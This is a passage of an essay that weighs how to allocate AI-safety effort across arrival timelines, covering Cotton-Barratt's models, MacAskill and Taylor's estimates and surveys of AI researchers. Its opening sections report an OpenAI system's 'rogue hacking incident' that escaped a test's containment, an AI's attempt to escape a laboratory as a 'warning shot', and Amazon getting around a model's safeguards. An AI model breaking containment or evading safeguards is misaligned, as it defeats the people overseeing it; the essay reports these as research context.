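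Reactions outside the company were more varied. For *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) interviewed several people who thought the attack should lead to binding rules. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, said it should make people take loss of control seriously. Jake Williams, a security researcher, strongly suspected an ordinary failure to contain a test. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his company had needed an unrestricted Chinese model to defend itself, because the safeguards on leading commercial models can't always distinguish studying an attack from preparing one. He wanted more open models without such restrictions, nearly the opposite of the lesson safety campaigners drew. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models further.

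This is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by smoke that people can always argue about, though his essay was about signs that AGI is near, and the July attack was mainly a sign of danger. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* calls an AI's attempt to escape from a laboratory a “warning shot” and an agreed sign that AGI is imminent a “fire alarm”. A warning shot can persuade people that AI is hard to control while they still think they have decades to learn how to control it.

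Governments had begun to respond before July, mostly because of what AI could do. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at finding security flaws that it alarmed American officials who had wanted to leave the industry alone. In June, President Trump ordered the government to strengthen its networks against AI attacks and invited companies to submit new models for testing thirty days before release. The order stated that submission was voluntary and that no licensing system was being created. That same week, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them, and lifted the controls two weeks later. Kahn and Forlini note that researchers had warned about such dangers for years, and that people had often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. Some suspected that AI companies were exaggerating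 the danger to make their products seem more powerful. This resembles the loss of credibility Hanson feared, although the companies' commercial motives may explain it better than premature warnings do.

After the attack, METR asked companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. This would make later warnings easier to interpret, but someone also has to decide beforehand how to respond to one. With a schedule of the kind Yudkowsky wanted, the OpenAI team could have known in late May whom to inform and when to stop the tests.

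## How much weight early arrival should get

People who decide to start work now still have to choose which arrival date to prepare for. Someone who expects advanced AI within two years might test the systems that companies are already building, while someone who expects it in thirty might train students or found a research institute. Putting the most effort into the most likely date can be a serious mistake, because an hour of work may do far more good on one timeline than on another.

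"Leverage" means how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. The expected value of work aimed at a timeline is its leverage multiplied by the timeline's probability. If early arrival has a 20 per cent chance and late arrival an 80 per cent chance, work aimed at early arrival has the higher expected value when its leverage is more than four times that of work aimed at late arrival.

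### Less time means less work

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that early arrival may deserve more effort than its probability suggests. If AI arrives late, people will have had decades to work on its dangers, probably in a richer world where those dangers get more attention. If it arrives early, only the people working now can help. They will have done much less work by the time a solution is needed, and extra work usually achieves more on a neglected problem.

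How much more it achieves depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt considers problems so poorly understood that their difficulty could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that making AI safe could take anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that each of the four tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 also adds 25 points, but takes a hundred times as much extra work. In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work *x*:

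chance of success = *a* + *c* ln *x*

The slope of this curve is *c*/*x*, where *x* is the total amount of work, so one more unit of work adds less when the total is larger. In the illustration *c* is about 0.11. An extra researcher-year raises the chance of success by about 1 in 9,000 if the total is 1,000 researcher-years, and by about 1 in 90,000 if the total is 10,000.

Cotton-Barratt applied this to two cases. In the early case, *S* (for "soon"), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. In the late case, *L*, it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He left out arrival after that because present work would probably matter less. For each case, *p* is its probability, *r* is the total work that people will have done on it by the time AI arrives, and *n* is how relevant today's work will prove to be. The *n* term allows for nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing what will help with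 a distant threat. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to *p* × *n*/*r*, and the comparison between the two cases is

*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)]

The constant *c* cancels out if the difficulty of the two problems is about equally uncertain. Even if the difficulty of one ranged over six powers of ten and that of the other over three, the answer would change only by a factor of two.

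Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

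Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra hour on the early case was therefore worth about three times as much as an extra hour on the late case, even though late arrival was more than four times as likely.

The two cases are equally good targets when the product is 1. With the median figures for relevance and total work, that happens when early arrival is a fifteenth as likely as late arrival, or about a 6 per cent chance against 94. If early arrival is less likely than that, the late case is the better target.

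The ratio of 3.3 applies only to the next hour of work and falls as more people move to the early case, so it does not mean that the early case should get three-quarters of all effort. Suppose the late case will receive 10,000 researcher-years in total and the early case 1,000. If people add work to the early case without taking any from the late one, the advantage disappears once the early total reaches 3,300, when the next hour does equal good in either case.

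### When work attracts more work

The calculation treats the amount of future work as fixed, which Cotton-Barratt considered its most questionable assumption. Someone who works on AI safety today may attract students and donors who then attract others. So he made a second model at the opposite extreme, in which work on each problem grows exponentially and a 1 per cent increase today means 1 per cent more work at every later date.

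Let *h* be the work that people have already done on a problem. One more unit increases it by a fraction 1/*h*, and growth preserves that fraction. The logarithm of the total therefore rises by about 1/*h* whether AI arrives in five years or fifty. The extra decades no longer make today's contribution less important, because the contribution grows along with everything else. The comparison becomes

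*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)]

With the median estimates, this is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late case is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case. The factor of 3 favours the early case because people had done only a third as much work on it. In this model, work on the two cases would be equally valuable if early arrival were a third as likely as late arrival, or 25 per cent against 75 per cent.

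Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He concluded that neither early nor late arrival was a better focus by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He thought work on late arrival was useful mainly for attracting attention and more work, and he saw weak support for giving early arrival more effort than it was getting.

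### How fragile the answer is

The estimates vary so much that the medians deserve little weight. In the direct-work model, multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. In the growth model, the products range from 0.17 to 17. These extremes exaggerate the disagreement, since they may combine different people's estimates, but Cotton-Barratt said that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion. Only the probabilities were estimated after a discussion. Each of the other figures came from five people's estimates, made without comparing reasons.

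The result also depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. If the chance of success rose with the square root of total work instead, the tenfold difference in resources would multiply the value of early work by only about 3.2, and the overall ratio would be 1.04, close to break-even. If returns didn't diminish at all, the ratio would be 0.33. Someone who thinks safety research mostly requires hiring enough people to test enough systems should therefore give early arrival less extra weight than someone who thinks the first few insights matter most.

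Uncertainty about future resources also weakens the argument, because the value of extra work in the model depends on the average of 1/*r*, not on 1 divided by the average of *r*. Suppose the late case is equally likely to receive 100 or 10,000 researcher-years. The average is 5,050, but extra work is worth so much more if the total is 100 that its expected value is the same as if the total were certain to be about 198. Everyone might lose interest for decades before a late arrival, and a contribution made today could then matter a great deal.

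The growth model makes late-focused work look better than it is, because it assumes that work keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives, even though a field may run out of recruits or money before then. Both models treat work on early arrival and work on late arrival as separate, although a method developed for early arrival may still be useful decades later.

Cotton-Barratt also asked which mistake people would make if nobody did any calculations. People like problems that are close and concrete, which pushes them towards early arrival, but they also hate looking silly, which pushes them away from it. If someone reasonably gives early arrival a 1 per cent chance, it almost certainly won't happen, and afterwards the chance will seem to have been practically zero. It is hard to ask people to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. He guessed that the fear of looking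 silly was the stronger influence, though he also worried that a large movement focused on early arrival could seem sure of its dates and lose credibility when they passed.

### The calculation with current forecasts

In 2015, the median estimate was that AI was about a fifth as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that. Forecasters now give similar odds for a much shorter period. In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, which makes arrival in that period about a quarter as likely as arrival later or never.

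Nobody has collected the new estimates needed for the other inputs, so the figures for them here are only illustrative. The 2015 medians for relevance and total work multiply to 15. A more cautious pair, equal relevance and five times as much total work on the late case, multiplies to 5. Neither figure for total work is outlandish. If annual work grows by 20 per cent a year, a field with 15 years gets nearly ten times as much new work as one with 5 years. If it grows by 10 per cent, the field with 15 years gets about five times as much.

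| Forecast | Early period | Probability, early to late | Value of early work, using 15 | Using 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's median, 2015 | Within 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Ord, 2026 | Within 5 years | 0.25 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | By 2039 | 0.33 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Before 2028 | 0.54 to 1.86 | 8 to 28 | 2.7 to 9.3 |

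The rows use different definitions of advanced AI and different early periods, so they can't be used to rank the forecasters. Even under the cautious experts' forecast, early-focused work comes out ahead if either set of illustrative figures is roughly right. The expert figure assumes arrival this century, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. It may be too low, since Todd found that AI experts had underestimated recent progress.

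The last row needs the most care because Lifland's group assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, and because a year is too short for most new projects. A project that needs three years cannot help if advanced AI arrives in 2027, so the formula gives its early value as zero whatever the forecast. But a researcher who could improve an AI company's monitoring next month might be extremely valuable in that case. The right weight for early arrival therefore depends on both the odds and what a person or organisation can finish in time.

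### What survival is worth at different dates

Cotton-Barratt's model values work only by its chance of preventing a catastrophe. It leaves out the possibility that the future would be better if AI arrived at one date than at another. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, adds that consideration. They compare timelines only by leverage, setting aside how likely each one is.

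They imagine that AI companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and describe how the world might differ.

| Date | Who is likely to lead | Likely state of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading American companies | Much like today, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI and a rapid increase in AI's abilities |
| 2035 | Probably an American company or government project, possibly China | Governments and businesses have had about a decade to get used to AI, and abilities probably increase more slowly |
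| 2045 | The United States or China, with about equal chances | AI is deeply embedded in the economy, and safety researchers have had twenty more years to learn and save |

They then separate two ways of improving the long-term future. People can make an AI takeover less likely, or make the future better if humanity keeps control, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. If *q* is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and *V* is the value of the future without one, the expected value of the future is *qV*. A small increase in *q* is therefore worth that increase multiplied by *V*, and an increase in *V* is worth that increase multiplied by *q*.

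Suppose *q* is 0.8 and *V* is 0.25, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025. Raising *V* by 0.01 is worth 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. Anyone who works to prevent a takeover should therefore care how good the world they save is likely to be, although this calculation doesn't show that raising *V* is easier than reducing the risk.

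MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, assuming no takeover. A later transition would probably be slower than a sudden one in 2027 and give institutions more warning, and researchers would have had more time to understand the problem. But waiting until 2045 makes China more likely to lead, which they expect to increase the danger of extreme concentration of power. It also leaves more years in which a war or an engineered pandemic could occur first.

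For the estimate, they assumed that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from outcomes close to the best possible, and that humanity must clear four hurdles to reach one. Each guessed the chance that humanity would clear each hurdle, given that it had avoided an AI takeover and cleared the previous ones.

| Hurdle | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
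| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all resources | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough of those with power start with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and can trade with those who disagree | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
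| All four multiplied | 0.21, 0.27, 0.16 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.042 |

Taylor's guess in the first row depends on which country gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. On the 2027 timeline, she gives China a 10 per cent chance of gaining one and the United States an 85 per cent chance. She thinks extreme concentration of power would follow about half the time under Chinese dominance and 22 per cent of the time under American dominance. The total risk is then 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24 per cent, which leaves a 76 per cent chance of avoiding it. By 2045 she expects American coups to be much less likely, but she gives China a 50 per cent chance of dominance, which cancels the improvement.

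MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about whether powerful people will have good enough values, so his totals are about a fifth to a quarter of hers. But the choice between timelines depends only on the ratio between their totals, which is similar for both people. By the note's calculation, the 2035 future is worth 1.29 times the 2027 future on Taylor's figures and 1.54 times on MacAskill's.

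The note makes a small arithmetical error, putting Taylor's total for 2045 at 0.14 when her four estimates multiply to about 0.16. Correcting it reduces her advantage for 2035 over 2045 from 93 per cent to about 75, which still leaves 2035 ahead. A larger problem is that little of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from extreme concentration of power, which MacAskill and Taylor name as the main drawback of short timelines. In their table, that hurdle accounts for an improvement of only 5 to 8 per cent between 2027 and 2035, and the two rows about values and reflection account for most of the rest. Taylor calls her numbers in those two rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure of his in the last one.

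Before doing the exercise, they thought the future would probably be most valuable on longer timelines. Afterwards they said they could easily put the short timeline first if they used a slightly different model or repeated the exercise on another day. They consider the lesson about multiplying by the value of the future more important than the numbers.

Dividing the value of early work by 1.29 or 1.54 adds that lesson to Cotton-Barratt's formula. With Ord's forecast and the 2015 medians, the early advantage falls from 3.8 to between about 2.4 and 2.9. With the more cautious inputs, it falls from 1.25 to between about 0.8 and 0.97, so late-focused work comes out slightly ahead. The timelines don't match exactly, but an adjustment of this size changes the choice only when it was already close.

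### Different advice for researchers and funders

The future may be less valuable if advanced AI arrives soon, but MacAskill and Taylor think some people can reduce the risk of takeover much more in that case. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI research became fully automated in 2035. Preparing for full automation in 2027 would have higher leverage only if the researcher could reduce the risk in that case by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well and can start at once could do this.

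The best way for funders to help depends on when AI research becomes fully automated. If that happens in 2027, the scarce resource will probably be talented people, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new organisations in so little time. If it happens around 2035, funders can build up projects gradually. They may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research about as well as humans, provided people can keep those systems under control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that funders concerned about AI takeover concentrate on timelines closer to 2035. They think work against takeover has the most leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work best suited to the early end of that range and money to the later end.

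For people who want to improve the future if humanity avoids a takeover, they tentatively favour timelines of more than ten years. Takeover is probably less likely on those timelines, so any improvement is more likely to matter. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60 per cent on a short timeline and 90 per cent on a long one, the same improvement would be worth 50 per cent more on the long one. But they are unsure whether people could achieve the same improvement on a long timeline. Safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies and might have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

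Which projects are most useful also depends on when AI arrives. Detailed plans that use existing techniques help most if it comes soon. Outreach to school pupils, support for junior politicians, and building a strong community of safety researchers in China all take longer to produce results. Some of this long-term work has to begin now, so people can't prepare for early arrival first and then, if they survive, for late arrival.

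This advice has become harder to follow since January. The end of 2027 was almost two years away then and is about thirteen months away now, so fewer people can contribute in time if advanced AI arrives early. The note also compares only leverage, so each person still has to multiply their leverage by the probability of each arrival date. A researcher with twice as much leverage in 2027 as in 2035 should still choose 2035 if arrival then is more than twice as likely.

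### Hedging and the portfolio

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more of the total effort than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it. A simplified example shows how large the adjustment can be. Suppose 100 researchers are choosing what to work on, early arrival has a 25 per cent chance, and the chance of success rises with the logarithm of work in either case. If AI arrives late, others will have joined them by then. The table shows how many of today's researchers should work on early arrival to maximise the overall chance of success.

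| Researchers who will join later anyway | What each late-focused researcher adds today | How many of the 100 should focus on early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | One researcher's work | 25 |
| 100 | One researcher's work | 50 |
| 300 | One researcher's work | 100 |
| 300 | Three researchers' work, through recruiting | 50 |
| 300 | Ten researchers' work, through recruiting | About 33 |

If nobody else will ever join, today's 100 researchers should divide their work between early and late arrival according to how likely each is. If 300 others are coming, all 100 should prepare for early arrival, even though it probably won't happen, because the newcomers can handle the late case. If today's researchers can recruit people who would otherwise never have joined, many of them should recruit instead. Diminishing returns are enough to justify dividing the work, even without any special fear of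 bad outcomes.

The example has a single planner who assigns everyone. In practice, each funder and researcher chooses separately, and the resulting mix can be poor even if every choice looks sensible. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes this argument in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. Suppose everyone agrees, correctly, that projects which help within 10 years are the most important. If each funder pays only for the few projects it ranks highest, without checking what the others fund, those projects get more money than they can use well, and a project that would help in 30 years gets none. People then stop proposing long-term projects because they don't expect funding, and funders, seeing no good proposals, conclude that they aren't missing much.

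Benson-Tilsen wants people to do work that would help if AGI arrived in 20 or 50 years, as well as work that would help in the next 10. One of his examples is enhancing human intelligence, since more capable people might solve problems that defeat today's researchers. His dates come from an older essay and look late beside current forecasts. He gave AGI a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving in the following 10 to 15 years, with a median of about 2075. He also believed that if AGI came within five years, everyone would die because nobody could make it safe in time. Someone that pessimistic about early arrival has little reason to prepare for it, because leverage depends on how much work can reduce the danger, not on how great the danger is. The funding argument doesn't depend on his dates, because it applies whenever many people follow the same ranking without looking at the total.

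In the Forethought essay, Ord also suspects that specialists neglect late arrival. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do much more to prepare for AI coming soon. But he believes the people already working on the problem hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. He isn't certain, because it's hard to see everything they are doing.

Ord argues for work aimed at later arrival partly because the world of 2035 will look unfamiliar. Different companies may lead, perhaps because a financial crash has ruined today's leaders. American limits on chip exports may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry. Unemployment from AI could have changed what voters will accept, and people who warned of early arrival may have lost credibility. Plans that depend heavily on today's companies and politicians would then be of little use. Ord would rather keep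 some effort for projects that can grow over many years. When he met the researcher Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, in which hundreds of people now work.

A slow project loses less of its value than people might expect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. With a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He adds that slow projects should also be discounted because safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

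One commenter on the essay agreed with much of it but thought most people should still focus on short timelines, because they are more neglected and more dangerous, and because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. The commenter gave full automation of AI research about a 25 per cent chance within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. Ord's figure of 20 per cent within five years is for a more demanding event, but the difference in forecasts could still explain much of their disagreement. Raising the probability of early arrival from 20 to 50 per cent raises the odds from 0.25 to 1, which quadruples the value of early-focused work relative to late-focused work.

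The commenter also argues that work for short timelines usually remains useful if timelines are long, while work for long timelines is less often useful if they are short. Suppose an early-focused project is worth 10 units if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late, while a late-focused project is worth 8 units if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. The early-focused project is better if early arrival has more than a 44 per cent chance. If that project is also worth 4 units when AI comes late, the threshold falls to 29 per cent.

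Whether the work carries over depends on the project. A better way to test AI systems, or a group of people who have learned to run such tests, may help for decades. But another reader pointed out that AI companies have used the possibility of early arrival to justify building the most advanced systems themselves, so that someone careful would be in the lead. If AI would otherwise have arrived late, that decision does harm by bringing it closer. The commenter also conceded that more people should focus on long timelines if much of the work should go into improving the future after takeover is avoided, and if that work has more leverage when AI arrives late. MacAskill and Taylor examine only the second condition and support it tentatively.

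### Plans that work at any date

Another response is to choose work that doesn't depend much on when advanced AI arrives. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a plan which needs revising after every new forecast is probably too fragile. Elmore campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models, and thinks that demand makes sense whether progress is faster or slower than people expect.

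Elmore also describes a common mistake, which is to abandon a project that would do the most good in 2029 and spend several months looking for a faster one that is usually worse. People who do this count only what the project will achieve when it is complete, and forget that it may do some good every year until then. They also ignore the possibility that AI will arrive after their median date. A campaign that builds support gradually can influence a decision in 2027, and have more influence if the decision comes in 2030.

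This is good advice about small changes in forecasts. A government probably needs the same laws against a danger whether it is five or seven years away. But commenters on Elmore's post named several decisions for which the date matters. Campaigners need to know whether the current American administration or a later one will make the important choices. Technical researchers need to know how closely the most dangerous systems will resemble today's. Going by Bostrom's models, a pause can also come at a better or worse moment. One commenter worried that asking for a pause too early could make people less willing to accept one later. Elmore replied that campaigns usually gain influence by using it, and that people need time to get used to an idea before a crisis.

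A plan that works whenever AI arrives is not always the best one. Suppose such a plan is worth 6 units at any date, while a second plan is worth 10 only if AI comes early and a third is worth 10 only if it comes late. If early and late arrival are equally likely, each specialised plan has an expected value of 5, so the flexible plan is best. If late arrival has a 75 per cent chance, the late plan has an expected value of 7.5 and is better than the flexible one. Flexibility is most valuable to people who can't tell whether either arrival time is likely enough to favour a specialised plan. A large group can also run both specialised plans, which is why Cotton-Barratt preferred separate efforts for different dates to a search for one strategy that handles them all.

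Mowshowitz does not consider a plan good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Mowshowitz had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that soon, and concluded that people need more time.

Cotton-Barratt's models take the arrival date as given, so they don't cover work to delay it. Suppose early arrival has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and late arrival a 15 per cent chance. A campaign to slow development that moves 10 percentage points of probability from early to late arrival then reduces the overall chance of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points, even if nobody discovers a better safety technique for either case. That gain depends on people using the extra years well, and anyone who considers only people now alive must weigh it against the deaths that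 earlier AI might have prevented.

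## Why many AI researchers do not work on the risk

Most AI researchers do not work on the risk from advanced AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, only 10.3 per cent said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Yet 70 per cent of those who answered a question about AI safety research wanted society to give it more priority. Many researchers apparently want this work done without thinking that they should do it themselves. Interviews and surveys since 2022 suggest several reasons for this besides the belief that advanced AI is far off.

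### Interviews before ChatGPT

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences the year before. At some point, 75 per cent of the interviewees said that humanity would eventually develop AGI, which Gates described loosely as AI general enough to do all current jobs. Of that group, 32 per cent expected it within 50 years, 40 per cent in 50 to 200 years and 18 per cent after more than 200 years, while 28 per cent gave a very wide range; some people gave more than one answer. Another 22 per cent of all the interviewees thought AGI would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current methods leading to it.

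Most of the researchers (76 per cent) had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. About 57 per cent accepted it at some point, and more than half of those had never heard of alignment before. Researchers who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument.

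Gates also asked some of them whether they would consider working on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. The others gave several reasons for staying out:

- It wasn't their problem, because they had other priorities, interests and skills.
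- They would want to see examples of the danger in existing systems.
- They weren't at the forefront of this kind of research and would be a poor fit.

The researchers mostly gave reasons about their own work and hardly mentioned dates. But Gates was less likely to ask people this question if they had already rejected the arguments or the possibility of AGI, so the answers underrepresent the strongest sceptics. The true share of interested researchers was probably below 13 in 55.

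Five or six months later, 51 per cent of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Nobody interviewed a comparison group about another subject, so some of the reported change may be due to politeness or to news about AI in the intervening months. Even if the replies are accurate, they suggest that changing researchers' beliefs is much easier than changing their work.

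### Too far away, but still a concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used transcripts of 42 of Gates's interviews to find the most common objections and turned them into nine survey statements. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at one of the same conferences, and 111 replied. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

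| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
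| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers and academics disagree widely about how distant AGI is and whether people overstate the danger. They disagree much less about whether technical researchers should be concerned, and both groups mostly reject the idea that safety work wastes time.

Forty-two per cent thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19 per cent of them agreed with both, because the two figures add up to 119 per cent.

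That isn't necessarily a contradiction. A catastrophe might not require AGI, since criminals could use a weaker system to help design a weapon. A person can also think a profession has a duty to watch for a danger without thinking every member should work on it. For example, an academic who studies medical images might want some colleagues to study catastrophic risks and still see no reason to change fields. And agreeing that researchers should be "concerned" doesn't commit a respondent to doing anything, so the 77 per cent probably includes many people who would never act on that concern.

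Answers to the two statements had a correlation of only −0.24 (at −1, people who agreed more with one would always agree less with the other). Answers to one statement therefore account for about 6 per cent of the variation in answers to the other, which is the square of the correlation. A researcher's belief that AGI is far off is a poor predictor of whether they think the profession should be concerned.

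Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Of the respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. (The paper's abstract says only 21 per cent had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or well.) Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was again weak, at −0.23. Causation could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

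Field directly tested the effect of reading by giving each respondent one of four passages at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. The changes in opinion were too small to show that any passage had an effect. A short passage may be less persuasive than a long conversation with Gates, but Field's experiment at least had a comparison group.

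The survey's sample is weak. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field attended. The averages for this group are all multiples of one-seventh, so it seems to have had only seven members. The survey is better evidence that academics hold a mixture of views than of exactly how many hold each one.

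### What researchers worry about most

A much larger survey suggests that few AI researchers see existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI, collected by a team at University College London in June and July 2024. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk.

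| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

The other 97 per cent of AI researchers may still take existential risk seriously, because the question asked only for their greatest worry, and no worry got more than 10.6 per cent. Misinformation was named by 9 per cent, but when the same people chose from a list of possible harms, disinformation was one of the three they picked most often.

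The categories also divide closely related fears. Answers saying that AI might not share human interests were counted under alignment and control, while fears that people would gradually lose power were counted under disempowerment. Together with existential risk, advanced AI and unspecified fears about safety, these two categories cover at most 12 per cent of answers, since one answer could count in up to three categories. Some of the people who named malicious use may also have had a catastrophe in mind. Still, at least three-quarters of the answers fall outside all of these categories, including malicious use, so the survey is good evidence that most AI researchers think of other problems first. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks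 than its benefits.

People who specialise in AI risk don't agree on a greatest worry either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds. Each chose the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 per cent of the experts, while 23.5 per cent picked concentration of power and 21.6 per cent picked dangerous AI capabilities. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

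The same experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. So even people who consider a catastrophe that likely often leave dangerous capabilities out of their top three. But "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, far less than extinction. The panel members were risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, so they were probably more worried than AI researchers in general. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask how much anyone could reduce each risk, which matters as much as its size to someone deciding what to work on.

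### More safety research, by someone else

AI Impacts asked about priorities more directly in its 2023 survey of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About half of the respondents answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. Of these, 34 per cent said "much more", 36 per cent "more", 22 per cent "about the same" and 8 per cent less or much less.

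The question defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks instead of improving its abilities. The examples included work on long-term existential risks, making AI systems easier to interpret, and studying how policy could increase the public benefits of AI. One version of the question also included reducing bias. A researcher who cared only about unfair hiring software could answer "much more", so the 70 per cent doesn't measure support for work on catastrophes.

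In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31 per cent thought it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, while 39 per cent thought it equally valuable and 30 per cent less valuable.

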